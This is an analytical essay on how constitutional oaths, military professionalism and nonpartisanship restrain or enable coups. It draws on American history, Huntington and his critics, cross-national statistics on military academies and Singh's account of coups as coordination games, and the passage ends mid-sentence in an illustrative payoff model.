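# Military ethos, constitutional oaths and nonpartisanship as restraints on seizures of power

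## What do officers swear, and how did staying out of politics become an American norm?

Armed forces in many democracies teach their officers to serve the constitution rather than whoever leads the government, and to stay out of party politics. Officers usually accept the first duty by swearing a constitutional oath, a promise of loyalty to a constitution rather than to a person, party or government. The second duty, nonpartisanship, requires soldiers not to act for a political party or publicly favour one, whatever they think in private. Both duties belong to a wider professional military ethos, the values and habits that officers learn as members of their profession, including their view of whom they serve. NDU Press (2017), the US National Defense University's publisher, treats the oath and the commission (the document that appoints an officer) as the basis of the ethic that American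 officers share.

Nobody seizes a state alone. Somebody has to pass on the orders, drive the vehicles, guard the ministries and arrest the opposition, and the plan can fail if enough of those people refuse. Anyone who relies on these norms assumes that an ethos learned over a career will lead enough of them to refuse. That assumption could be wrong, because a seizure may need fewer people than its opponents hope, and because those who do refuse may be acting out of fear, or on a guess about who will win, and cite the oath afterwards. This matters outside armies too, because researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems may come to hold technology as decisive as an army, and they have no comparable tradition.

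### Three situations

A coup is an illegal attempt by members of the state apparatus, usually soldiers, to remove the people who govern. An officer's duties both require him to side with the government against a coup. He must obey it under civilian control, the principle that lawful civilian authorities decide policy and the use of force, and he must protect it out of loyalty to the constitution. Refusing to join is still difficult because the order may come from his own colonel, whom he has obeyed every day for years.

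In a self-coup, the sitting leader illegally takes powers that belong to the legislature, the courts or the voters. Because he is the lawful head of the government, he can give his orders through the ordinary chain of command. Officers have a reason to comply if they understand their ethos as obedience to civilians, but a reason to refuse if they understand it as loyalty to the constitution. The leader will normally also have a legal argument, so officers have to take a side in a legal dispute, which their nonpartisan training has taught them to leave to others.

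A government may order troops to repress a protest during a seizure of power, to keep a failing regime in place, or because there is a real riot. Many legal systems require soldiers to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality is obvious to an ordinary soldier. That covers an order to fire on people sitting peacefully in a square, but probably not an order to close the roads into it. A leader can do much to seize or keep power with orders that are not manifestly unlawful.

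The law professor Atkinson (2023), in *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals*, describes the conflict as one between two duties that all professionals have. They must use their knowledge for their principal's purposes rather than their own, and they must also see that the principal does not abuse that knowledge. Atkinson faults Samuel Huntington, whose theory of military professionalism has dominated American thinking since 1957, for leaving out the second duty. Atkinson wants officers to think of themselves as guardians of the republic. That would help in a self-coup, but it would also give a reason to act to any officer who decides that an elected government is endangering the republic. Officers in several countries have justified coups in those terms.

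### What the oaths contain

American military officers take the same oath as civilian officials, printed in the U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2017). Everyone who holds an office in the civil service or the uniformed services must take it, except the president. Officers swear to "support and defend the Constitution of the United States against all enemies ...", to bear it true faith and allegiance, and to discharge the duties of their office well. They also swear that they take the obligation freely. The oath names no person and includes no promise to obey anyone. Officers' duty to obey lawful orders comes from military law.

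Enlisted soldiers make the same promise to the Constitution as officers, but in the U.S. Code's *Enlistment oath* they also swear to obey the orders of the president and of the officers above them, "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice", the statute that governs military discipline. That qualification ties their obedience to law. Even so, when a president attempts a self-coup, a private has sworn both to defend the Constitution and to obey the president, while his captain has made only the first of these promises. Congress added the Constitution to the enlisted oath only in 1962. Before that, recruits swore allegiance to the United States of America.

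Keskel (2002), then an Air Force lieutenant colonel, argues in *The Oath of Office* that officers owe allegiance to all three branches of government because they swear to support the Constitution, which divides power among them, even though the chain of command ends at the president. He also calls the oath's wording purposely vague and considers this an advantage over the Soviet oath, which bound officers to carry out orders "unquestioningly". But the vagueness has a drawback he does not dwell on. If the president and Congress accuse each other of breaking the Constitution, an officer cannot tell from the oath who decides which of them is right.

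British soldiers swear allegiance to the monarch. When a member of the public asked the Ministry of Defence (2021) whether the oath obliges a soldier to serve the Queen, the government or the people, the Army replied with the text and a note explaining that soldiers put their own interests below those of the unit, the Army and the nation "as represented by the Crown". The British Army's *First Officer Cadets swear oath of allegiance to the King* reproduces the oath that officer cadets now take at Sandhurst. They promise true allegiance to King Charles III and his heirs, to defend them "in person, crown and dignity", and to obey all orders of the King and of "the generals and officers set over me", but the oath does not mention Parliament, the law or the constitution.

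British soldiers swear allegiance to the monarch, who does not govern. The King alone can declare war, for example, but only on the advice of ministers, according to the Royal Family website. A prime minister who wanted the army for himself would be seeking the obedience of soldiers who had sworn to somebody else. German soldiers after 1934 also swore to a person, Adolf Hitler, but he did govern. The wording of an oath therefore reveals little unless one also knows who holds power. Britain's feudal oath seems to have the worst wording of the three for resisting a leader, yet the country has gone more than three centuries without a military coup.

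### Newburgh, 1783

The founding story of American military restraint is older than the Constitution. In March 1783 the war against Britain was nearly over and the Continental Army was camped at Newburgh, New York, largely unpaid. Congress had promised the officers half pay for life but, with no power to tax, had done nothing to provide it. A group of officers petitioned for a lump sum instead. According to Coffman's *The Army Officer and the Constitution*, the petition suited a set of civilian politicians, among them Robert Morris and Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a national tax and a stronger central government. They invited the army into politics by encouraging the officers to press harder.

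On 10 March two anonymous letters circulated in the camp. One summoned the officers to a meeting. The other, according to the encyclopedia entry *Newburgh Addresses*, proposed that they warn Congress that they would refuse to disband if peace came, and that if the war went on they would "retire to some unsettled country" and leave Congress without an army. George Washington objected to the meeting, called his own for 15 March and asked for a report of it, which implied that he would not attend, but he came. His *Address to the Officers of the Army* opened by condemning the anonymous summons as "unmilitary" and "subversive of all order and discipline". According to the historian Devereaux (2025), in *Collections*, Washington then took out a letter from Congress, fumbled with it, and put on spectacles that his officers had never seen, remarking that he had grown grey and almost blind in his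 country's service. After he left, the officers voted their "unshaken confidence" in Congress.

Historians have long disputed how close the Newburgh affair came to a coup. Richard Kohn used the words "Coup d'Etat" in the title of a 1970 article, and by 1974 he and C. Edward Skeen were arguing over the affair in the same journal, according to the bibliography in Mount Vernon's *Newburgh Conspiracy*. Coffman follows Kohn and calls Newburgh the only major threat to civil supremacy in American history. David Head disagrees in a more recent book, *A Crisis of Peace*. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's review, Head thinks that eighteenth-century Americans saw plots everywhere, and that if we discount their language, the documents show politicians and officers dealing with each other in the ordinary way of the time.

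Washington's own letters can support either side. In his *Letter to Joseph Jones*, a member of Congress, he wrote on 12 March that the army had been "apparently extremely quiet" until four days earlier, although Philadelphia had been hearing of "dangerous combinations". But he also told Hamilton that he had been obliged to rescue the officers from "a gulf of civil horror". Devereaux's position seems the safest. He doubts that anyone can show that officers contemplated a real coup, but he sees a plain attempt to turn the officer corps into a faction that could tip a vote in Congress. The threat in the anonymous letter was, after all, to withhold the army or remove it, not to march on the capital.

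Coffman gives three reasons why nothing came of it: Washington, the habit of subordination that these citizen officers brought from colonial life, and political institutions that they thought legitimate. Money was another reason, since Congress soon afterwards granted the officers five years of full pay. A professional ethos is an unlikely explanation, because the United States had no military academy or career officer corps in 1783. Continental officers had sworn an oath of allegiance, which survives in the National Archives' *George Washington's Oath of Allegiance*. Washington signed it at Valley Forge in 1778, in the middle of the war and nine years before the Constitution was written.

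In December 1783 Washington went before Congress at Annapolis, handed back his commission and went home. A major who teaches the oath at West Point, the Army's academy, still starts from Washington's example when he explains healthy relations between soldiers and civilians in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *West Point cadets taking the oath of office*. In a tribute quoted by Hudson Valley One, Thomas Jefferson said that "the moderation and virtue of a single character" had probably kept the revolution from ending as most others had. That praise also implies that the country had so far depended on one man's temperament.

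### Partisan generals

The officer corps did not become nonpartisan over the next eighty years, and political leaders were not trying to make it so. Jefferson founded West Point in 1802 partly, according to Devereaux, to break the Federalist party's hold on the officer corps by opening a way in for his own Republicans. Winfield Scott ran for president as the Whig candidate in 1852 while commanding general of the Army. George McClellan, who had led the Union's main army until Abraham Lincoln dismissed him, ran against Lincoln in 1864, during the Civil War, and kept his commission until election day.

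Either candidacy would look like a scandal today. But both men lost, and neither asked any regiment to resist the result. Nonpartisanship and civilian control are separate norms, and nineteenth-century America had a good deal of civilian control with very little nonpartisanship.

### The officers who left in 1861

Southern secession tested officers' loyalty much more severely. Plante (2010), in *I Have the Honor to Tender the Resignation*, counts about 1,080 active Army officers in June 1860, of whom 286, just over a quarter, resigned or were dismissed and joined the Confederacy. Coffman puts the share at 28.2 per cent. Of the Navy's 1,554 officers, about 311 later held commissions or warrants in the Confederate navy, and 19 of the 63 Marine officers tendered their resignations to join the Confederate Marines. At West Point, 65 of the 68 Southern cadets had left by the end of April 1861,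 some by choice and others because they refused to swear support for the Union (American Battlefield Trust, *US Military Academy, West Point, NY*).

These officers had all sworn an oath, but not today's one. In 1789 Congress required a promise to support the Constitution, then dropped it the following year, apparently because members thought it superfluous. In the 1830 version, printed in Army MWR's *I Do Solemnly Swear*, officers swore to bear true allegiance to the United States, to serve against "all their enemies or opposers whatsoever", and to obey the president. Enlisted men swore in the same terms, and Plante finds that about 26 of nearly 15,000 left for the South.

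The figures behind that contrast don't show which group took its oath more seriously, because an officer could resign his commission and argue that his oath had ended with it, while an enlisted man had signed on for a term and could leave only by deserting. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Going South* describes two views that people have held of the officers ever since. One is that they had a right to resign without prejudice and choose their side, and the other is that an oath is worth little if a nation cannot depend on its officers in a crisis. The government lost patience with the resignations during 1861. When John Tattnall, a Marine lieutenant serving with the squadron off Africa, tried to resign that autumn, his captain refused him twice. The secretary of the navy then dismissed him and had him locked up in Boston harbour.

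Few of the officers who left reasoned from the Constitution. Robert E. Lee wrote privately in January 1861 that he did not believe its framers had considered secession a right. He accepted promotion to colonel in late March and resigned three weeks later, after Virginia seceded. Another officer, the young E. P. Alexander, explained himself by saying, "I must go with my people." Northern critics blamed West Point and cited a textbook by William Rawle that endorsed a state's right to secede. Coffman shows that their case was thin, since the academy certainly used the book in only one year, 1825–26, and its graduates left at a slightly lower rate than the officer corps as a whole.

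Statistical work suggests that careers and property influenced whether West Point graduates fought in the Civil War and which side they chose. White (2023) assembled data on every graduate of the classes of 1802 to 1861 who was alive when the war began. Those who had reached a higher rank before the war were more likely to fight in it, especially if they sided with the Union. Graduates involved in Southern cash crops were much less likely to side with the Union, and this involvement drew even Northern and Border State men towards the Confederacy. These correlations cannot show what any one man felt about his oath, but they are evidence against the idea that shared training and a shared promise determined what graduates did.

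Most officers nevertheless stayed, some against their inclinations. Scott, a Virginian, thought it best to let the seceding states alone. But when Lincoln decided on war, Scott, by then 74, carried out his orders as well as he could.

Congress required new oaths after the existing one failed to keep a quarter of the Army's officers from leaving. In August 1861 it made West Point cadets swear to place the United States above any allegiance to a state, and in July 1862 it imposed what became the "Ironclad Test Oath" on every federal officer, civil and military. In the first half of the 176-word oath, the officer swore that he had never borne arms against the United States or helped those who did. In the second half, he promised to defend the Constitution against enemies foreign and domestic, a phrase this oath introduced. Lincoln disliked the first half and thought it "enough if the man does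 no wrong hereafter". An act of 1868 let some officials swear only the second half, and in 1884 Congress repealed the first. American officers have sworn the second half ever since.

### Professional reform and George Marshall

The reforms that followed the Civil War aimed at competence. William T. Sherman, who commanded the Army from 1869, promoted the ideas of Emory Upton, an officer who in 1875 proposed a body like the Prussian general staff, with trained planners under a single chief. Congress voted the proposals down because it feared such a body might threaten civilian government. Secretary of War Elihu Root secured a General Staff Act in 1903, but the staff it created could only supervise and coordinate, and by 1914 it had twenty-two officers. Devereaux counts this suspicion of a general staff among the successes of the American system, and cites Germany in 1918, when Erich Ludendorff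 of the general staff was in effect running the country.

Nonpartisanship developed alongside these reforms, and nobody can say exactly when it began. West Point, the naval academy at Annapolis and the schools for senior officers came to teach that an officer serves the country without regard to party. Devereaux doubts that schooling alone explains the norm, since German officers were also extensively schooled. He describes a three-way bargain in which officers stay out of domestic politics, politicians don't use them in it, and the public gives the military unusual trust in return. If he is right, officers cannot maintain the norm by themselves, because a president can break the bargain by using them for political ends.

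Officers still received little instruction in the Constitution itself. Coffman found that the examination one candidate for a commission took in 1901 had five questions on the subject, including who holds the executive power and what a writ of habeas corpus is. A century later, Keskel complained that too few officers read the Constitution before swearing to defend it. *Renewing Democracy Through Oath Education at the Air Force Academy*, written by instructors there and published in War on the Rocks, calls for a "democracy ethos" to go with the "warrior ethos" that cadets already learn.

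The candidate of 1901 was George C. Marshall, who became the Army's chief of staff in the Second World War and the model of the nonpartisan officer. The law allowed Marshall to vote, but he abstained on personal principle, so that no politician of either party could take him for an opponent. Many American officers still follow his example. His own generation was less strict about staying out of politics. In April 1951 a Republican congressman read out in the House a letter from General Douglas MacArthur that sharply criticised President Harry Truman's conduct of the Korean War. Truman removed MacArthur from command, to great public anger. Marshall was by then Truman's secretary of defense, a post the law reserved for civilians, which he could hold only because Congress had granted him an exemption. In 1952 Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's other great commander of the war against Germany and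 Japan, won the presidency as a Republican.

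## Does professionalism keep officers out of politics or give them a reason to step in?

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington offered a theory of why officers stay out of politics. The book caused an uproar at first, partly because he admired the Prussian military model, which Congress had distrusted after the Civil War. But by 2015, Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, could write that soldiers had been "raised on Huntingtonian logic" since they were junior lieutenants (quoted in Risa Brooks, *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, 2020).

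### From autonomy to neutrality

Huntington wanted to know how civilians could control an army without making it worse at fighting. A ruling party can fill the officer corps with its own supporters, but then it gets officers chosen for their politics. Huntington preferred "objective control", in which politicians leave officers to run their own training, promotions and operations. In his account, officers use that autonomy to become experts in the "management of violence", a phrase he took from Harold Lasswell. Their expertise and shared life give them a corporate identity as a profession with its own standards, like doctors. They come to see politics as a danger to the profession, because it would distract them from their work and split them into factions, so they leave it to the politicians.

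Professionalism, according to Huntington, produces an officer corps that will obey "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*). This is a good rule against an ordinary coup, since a colonel who has just occupied a ministry has no legitimate authority. It helps much less in a self-coup, because the leader had legitimate authority beforehand and the rule does not settle who decides whether he still has it.

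Huntington also thought officers could disobey a politician who orders something militarily absurd on a matter with no political side, since in that case "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience". He meant this exception to be narrow, but somebody has to decide which matters are purely military, and officers will usually think they are the best judges of that.

Marshall, whom American officers hold up as the model of nonpartisanship, apparently did not share Huntington's view that officers had to live and think apart from society to be professional. Huntington followed Emory Upton, who wanted a standing force under professional officers. General John McAuley Palmer objected that giving regulars a monopoly of command would repudiate Washington's army of citizen-soldiers, and Marshall drew on Palmer when he called for universal military training.

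### The charge of circularity

Brooks objects that Huntington measured professionalism partly by the absence of political behaviour, which is the result professionalism was supposed to produce. If professionalism is measured this way, no coup could count against the theory. Even if a general with the best education his country offers, promoted on merit throughout, overthrew the government, a follower of Huntington could reply that the coup showed he was unprofessional.

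The way out is to define professionalism by something other than good conduct. Social scientists had already done this for the military as a whole. Watts's *Whose Professionalism?* recounts that armies behaved so variously that scholars began defining them by the means they use instead of their purposes or norms, which is how Lasswell's phrase "the management of violence" became standard. Someone skilled at managing violence can hold any politics, so once professionalism means training, expertise and promotion on merit, Huntington's claim that professionals stay neutral could turn out to be false.

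Some evidence supports Huntington's view that professionalism keeps officers out of politics. *Crises and Crisis Generations* (White, 2016) uses data on serving officers in national governing bodies from 1964 to 2008 and finds that militaries withdrew from government after major international crises. They withdrew in two waves, one soon after the crisis and another years or decades later, when the junior officers of the time had become generals. Withdrawal was quicker after defeats and stalemates. In China, men who had been junior officers in the Korean War were senior by the 1980s, when the army left the governing bodies wholesale. By then, Deng Xiaoping had told military schools that they could spend 70 per cent of their teaching hours on military subjects and only 30 per cent on politics. Huntington would have expected this, since a dangerous enemy gives officers a strong reason to concentrate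 on fighting.

However, White counted officers in government posts, and an army with few such posts may still be able to remove a president. The withdrawal was also strongest outside security policy, where officers in some cases gained influence. Defeat does not always make an army withdraw from politics, either. The Egyptian officers who seized power in 1952 acted partly out of humiliation at their defeat in Palestine, and White notes that the army's role in government shrank only after the 1967 war with Israel.

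### Serving the state against the government

The British political scientist Samuel Finer answered Huntington in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). According to *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (2014), the book drew attention to a class of countries whose armed forces repeatedly interfered with their governments. Finer accepted that professionalism can restrain officers but thought it could also push them into politics. *Pitfalls of Professionalism?*, by Böhmelt, Escribà Folch and Pilster, sets out how. A professional officer may see himself as the servant of the permanent state rather than of the government in office. He may fight ministers over recruitment, promotion or equipment because he considers these his profession's business. He may also resent being used against the government's opponents at home.

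People hope for that resentment when a government orders soldiers to fire on a crowd. But an officer who thinks a government is misusing the army may also decide that the government should fall, and he can help bring it down without using force. Finer counted omissions as intervention too, so by his definition troops who stay in barracks while others depose the president have intervened in politics. He concluded that professionalism is safe only when officers also accept civilian supremacy, a belief that does not come automatically with competence.

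Andrew Milburn bases an American version of the argument on the officer's oath. Writing in a US military journal in 2010, he held that the oath and code of ethics give an officer "moral autonomy" and oblige him to disobey orders likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates, unless the benefit clearly outweighs the harm. Brooks thinks Huntington would have considered this heresy, but that it fits how most professions see themselves. Nobody objects when doctors campaign on health policy. The best reply she records is that an officer's client is the whole country, which has a deeper interest in civilian control than in getting any one decision right. Feaver, looking back on thirty years of American civil-military relations, writes that civilians have "the right to be wrong". He adds that this strains military professionalism, as one would expect, because expertise consists largely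 in knowing when other people are wrong.

Atkinson finds the same tension inside Huntington's own book. Huntington begins by calling for officers who obey any legitimate civilian regime, and ends by promising that nations could find security and even redemption by adopting military values. An officer who believes that promise has some reason to doubt the duty to obey.

Alfred Stepan, who studied the Brazilian army, argued that the effect of professionalism depends on what officers are professional about. If they train to fight foreign armies, their work keeps them away from domestic politics. In the "new professionalism" he found in Latin America, they trained to defeat subversion at home. If subversion grows out of poverty, inflation and bad government, these become military subjects too, and officers studied them alongside civilians at Brazil's Higher War College. As officers became better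 at this work, they had more reason to think they could run the country. In 1964 these officers, who had both schooling and a corporate identity, overthrew President João Goulart, and the military governed Brazil for the next twenty-one years. Böhmelt and colleagues report that Stepan found academies teaching a similar doctrine in Argentina and Uruguay.

J. Samuel Fitch interviewed officers in Argentina and Ecuador about how they understood their role. *The Armed Forces and Democracy in Latin America* (1998), which draws on those interviews, describes beliefs ranging from plain obedience to elected civilians to a standing duty to watch over the nation. Conditional loyalty lies between the two, with the officer obeying the government as long as it governs tolerably. Such an officer can look exactly like Huntington's neutral professional for years, until a crisis persuades him that the government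 no longer meets that condition.

### Guardian clauses in law

Some laws have included Finer's distinction between the state and its government. Guardian intervention is military action against a government that officers justify as protecting the state, the nation or the constitution. Turkish officers could cite Article 35 of the Internal Service Law, which dates from the military rule that followed the 1960 coup. It made it the armed forces' duty to protect and watch over the Turkish homeland and the republic as defined in the constitution. The generals who seized power in 1980 cited the article. In 2013 parliament rewrote it to direct the armed forces against threats from abroad, but a faction of the army attempted another coup three years later.

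The statute was only part of what Turkish officers learned. The academy's stated principles required cadets to develop according to the ideas of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, including secularism and nationalism. Böhmelt and colleagues note that officers justified the coups of 1960, 1971 and 1980 as preserving these ideas. Officers with that education probably did not need Article 35 to persuade them to intervene, but it let them say that they were obeying the law.

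In Brazil the dispute was over the constitution. Article 142 of the 1988 text places the armed forces under the president's supreme authority and charges them with defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, at the request of any of those powers, maintaining law and order. Some jurists, most notably Ives Gandra Martins, took this to mean that the military could step in as arbiter when the president, Congress and the courts were in conflict. The Supreme Federal Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2024, after a group of officers and politicians had plotted to overturn the result of the 2022 election.

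Neither clause mentions a coup, but each gives soldiers something to protect and leaves it unclear who decides when it is in danger. The American oath to defend the Constitution against domestic enemies could be read in a similar way, but few American officers have tried to do so, so the wording alone cannot explain much. Amendments and court rulings make it harder to claim legal cover, which may matter a good deal to a hesitant officer but will matter less to one who sees the court as part of the danger.

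### What academies do to the risk of a coup

Böhmelt and colleagues tested the effect of professionalism across countries. Their indicator was whether a country had a military academy, a state school that trains cadets to become officers. This avoids the circularity in Huntington's argument because the indicator does not depend on what officers later do.

The data run from 1950 to 2004. Of 7,909 country-years (one country observed for one year), 381 (4.8 per cent) had at least one coup attempt. The data cover academies in 5,088 country-years. About half the countries had an academy in some years but not in others. The models estimate how the odds of a coup attempt differ when a country has an academy, and the fuller ones control for regime type, income, economic growth, political unrest, and the size and funding of the armed forces.

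In every version of the model, countries with a military academy had a higher yearly probability of a coup attempt, by 1.5, 2.3 or 1.6 percentage points depending on the controls. In the model with the largest increase, the odds of an attempt were roughly double. For comparison, the risk in democracies was 1.9 points lower than in regimes that mix democratic and authoritarian features.

Military academies may make coups more likely for two reasons. The first, proposed by Finer, is that academies give officers shared values that can set them against a government. The second is that plotters need to know whom they can approach without being betrayed, and men who trained together as cadets often trust one another for life. The core group behind Thailand's 1981 coup attempt came from a single academy class, and officers from another class led the 1991 coup. The timing in the data supports the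 second explanation. A graduate needs at least ten years, and often fifteen, to reach a rank from which he can organise a coup, and the estimated effect is larger when the academy existed fifteen to nineteen years earlier than when it existed the year before.

James Quinlivan had argued almost the opposite about Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iraq. He thought education helped rulers there with coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder, because skilled officers see the military risks of an attempt more clearly and depend on detailed plans that the security services can discover. That may well be true of those three countries, but academies are associated with more coup attempts on average, which suggests that it isn't the usual effect.

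Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that the danger lies mostly outside democracies, and they think it unlikely that Sandhurst or West Point threatens the country that runs it. That view is sensible, but their figures give it limited support. When they analyse each kind of regime separately, the coefficient for democracies is 0.86, slightly larger than the 0.78 for autocracies. The democratic result is not statistically significant because the estimate is so imprecise. The sample contains only 32 years with a coup attempt, and the standard error is compatible with anything from a fall of a quarter in the odds to a sevenfold rise. They found no sign that academies reduce the risk in democracies. They suggest that academies there may teach officers both to value the military's corporate interests, which raises the risk, and to accept civilian control, which lowers it, so that the two effects cancel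 out.

Checks by Böhmelt and colleagues indicate that countries with strong militaries are more likely to have academies, so part of the association may reflect military strength that the controls miss. An academy is also an imperfect indicator of professionalism. Israel long drew most of its ground-force officers from the ranks, and one study that Böhmelt and colleagues cite describes these officers as sharing a general Israeli ethos rather than a military ethic separate from society. That army would be less professional by Huntington's definition, although few people would consider it less competent.

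### Teaching the norm to foreign officers

Researchers disagree about whether American instruction in civilian control helps keep foreign officers out of politics. Ruby and Gibler (2010) argued that American military education for foreign officers encourages political stability and makes their armed forces more democratic by teaching them to accept civilian superiority. Savage and Caverley (2017), using data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, found that training more officers under American programmes made a coup more likely, even though the main programme explicitly teaches respect for civilian control.

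Savage and Caverley argue that a ruler who receives weapons or money can use some of them to protect himself, but skill and prestige stay with the officers who acquired them. Foreign-trained officers also know how to present a coup in terms that the US government might accept. If they are right, a course can improve the attitudes of most of its students and still raise the risk of a coup, because the few who want one have become better at it.

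American trainers teach soldiers both to respect human rights and to defer to civilians, but these norms conflict when a minister orders troops to fire on demonstrators. Renanah Miles Joyce's *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022) tested how soldiers respond to such conflicts through a survey experiment in the Armed Forces of Liberia, which the United States had helped to rebuild after the civil war. American policy is based on the assumption that soldiers will put human rights first. Joyce argues that they tend to fall back on a third norm, the cohesion of their own force, and her results gave that view some preliminary support. Survey answers from one small army are weak evidence of how soldiers would act in a real crisis. Still, relying on cohesion is worrying, because a unit determined to stay together may either refuse an order or carry it out, depending on what its leaders decide.

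### Apolitical officers under political pressure

The officers in these studies mostly had too much confidence in their role in politics, whereas Brooks is concerned with American officers who believe they have no such role. An officer who has learned that professionals are apolitical, and that he is a professional, may conclude that whatever he does is apolitical. He then judges his acts by their intention and overlooks their effect. For example, a general who resigns in protest to satisfy his conscience may rouse public opposition that prevents an elected president from carrying out a policy. In a survey Brooks cites, more than a third of officers at the National Defense University did not think that mass resignations against a policy would be a crisis in civil-military relations.

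The military as an institution can make the same mistake. If it assumes that professionals are apolitical by definition, it has little reason to teach them what the norm requires or to look for breaches. One Army major wrote that among his peers "political" is almost universally a slur, which makes it awkward for commanders to admit that their subordinates are behaving politically.

Brooks thinks these habits leave senior officers badly prepared for a leader who wants to use them. At a naval ceremony in July 2017, President Donald Trump urged the military personnel present to lobby Congress for his legislative priorities. Officers who fear entering a partisan argument may say nothing in such cases, and the public can take their silence for support. They may go along with a request because they think staying out of politics means deferring to civilians, whatever they ask. Or they may delay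 and dilute the president's orders, which protects the institution but is a kind of resistance that voters cannot easily see or judge.

Huntington's critics have wanted officers educated differently since at least 1960, when the sociologist Morris Janowitz argued that officers should avoid partisan activity but understand politics and share the values of civilian society. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) objects that Huntington tried to separate military operations from the politics they serve, and that his ideas still shape officers. Brooks calls for a new framework for professionalism that specifies which political acts are improper for officers and why. She argues persuasively that the old one is too vague. But her evidence comes mainly from opinion surveys and recent episodes, so it cannot show whether officers taught a better framework would resist a president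 more wisely.

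## Once a coup begins, do officers follow their norms or their guess about who will win?

Officers have less time to think in a coup than when they answer a survey about their role. A captain may hear on the radio that the army has taken power, fail to reach his colonel by telephone, and have a few hours to decide whether his company defends the government, joins the rebels or stays in barracks. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how officers make that decision. He drew on about 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups, and on a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, of which just over half (238) succeeded. Seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and the eighth is the Soviet coup of 1991.

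### Battle, election or coordination game

Singh argues that the two sides in a coup avoid heavy fighting because they belong to the same nation and want to govern it afterwards. The side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or runs, according to the historian Orbach's (2017) summary of Singh's argument in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz thinks this helps explain why coups are rarely bloody. By contrast, Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* takes the common view that a coup is a battle which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and it stresses secrecy, speed and tactics.

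Singh rejects other scholars' view that a coup is a violent election, in which the side with more support wins. If that view were right, norms would matter a great deal, because an army of convinced constitutionalists would defeat every coup. He rejects it largely because most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana, rebels and loyalists alike, said that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. Popular rebels can also fail. Hugo Chávez had widespread support when he tried to overthrow Venezuela's president in 1992, but in Singh's view he lost because his side put out a garbled message.

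Singh prefers to see a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. His version is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening at different events, but each would rather go to the other's event than go alone. Officers likewise prefer different governments, but most would rather live under the one they dislike than fight half their own army, so they try to work out which side the others will back and then back it too.

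Officers sometimes back the likely winner out of concern for the country rather than cowardice. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), an interview, Singh describes officers who supported the side that was starting to win, although they preferred the other, because they feared dragging the country into bloodshed. The Spanish Civil War began with a coup that neither side could finish, and he thinks soldiers are still troubled by the memory. An officer who reasons this way is following the part of his professional ethos that concerns keeping the army whole and his soldiers alive, but following it helps whichever side looks likely to win.

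### Rank and credibility

Singh sorted attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle, and soldiers from private to captain lead coups from the bottom. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 197 of Singh's 471 attempts as coming from the middle or bottom. The success rate rises with the leaders' rank.

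That pattern is hard to explain if coups are like battles, since colonels have the most direct control of troops and should do best. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they have the connections and standing to persuade other officers that the outcome is settled, whereas a captain who claims to speak for the whole army is harder to believe. But Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, points out that the statistical case for Singh's theory depends on only two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcome of earlier coups, and that higher rank may just bring more hard power.

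Newer data confirm the pattern but do not settle that dispute. Albrecht and colleagues counted 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 229 succeeded, and classified them by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite rather than by rank. They count Egypt's 1954 coup as one from above because Gamal Abdel Nasser, though only a colonel, sat in the ruling junta. Coups from above still succeeded much more often. A chief of staff or junta member is more believable than an unknown major but can also give orders to more people, so the comparison cannot separate the two advantages.

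### What a broadcast does

If plotters telephone twenty commanders and tell each one that the other nineteen have joined, each commander knows what he heard, but not what the others heard or whether they believed it. If the plotters make the same claim on national radio, each commander knows that the others are listening and that they know he is listening too. The claim may be false, but it is now common knowledge that the plotters control the station and have made the claim, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Good Authority, a political science site, traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

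Singh calls the tactic "making a fact". Its success depends on what the plotters broadcast as well as on their holding the station. A speech about the government's corruption gives listeners a reason to want the coup to succeed, which is the wrong message if they are wondering whether it will. According to Orbach, Singh would advise plotters to announce that the coup has already won and that the important commanders have pledged their support. Enough officers may believe this for the coup to succeed.

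In April 1967 a group of junior officers in Ghana came close to overthrowing the National Liberation Council, a military government that had taken power in a coup the year before. They gained control of the messaging and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup". Senior officers could not tell how much of the army was behind the announcement, so they did not oppose the plotters. Then some mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh uses the case to support his theory, because loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination.

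She has a point, but the two readings are compatible. The broadcast held back the senior officers, who far outranked the plotters, and that is hard to explain if a coup is a battle. But it did not hold back the officers who made the arrests. They may have cared more about their duty than about the odds, or they may have seen at close range how few rebels there were. We can't tell which from the outcome.

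### A model of one officer's choice

This model is an illustration made for this text, not a result from the literature. An officer can join a coup or stay loyal, and he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. If he joins, he gains *W* when it succeeds and loses *L* when it fails. If he stays loyal, he loses *D* when it succeeds, perhaps his job or his life, and gains a reward *R* when it fails. If he joins, he also loses *m* whether or not the coup succeeds, because he has violated his norm against coups.

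| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | *W* − *m* | −*L* − *m* |
| He stays loyal | −*D* | *R* |

Joining is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *m* to him on average, and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*)*R* − *pD*. He joins when the first amount is larger, which happens when

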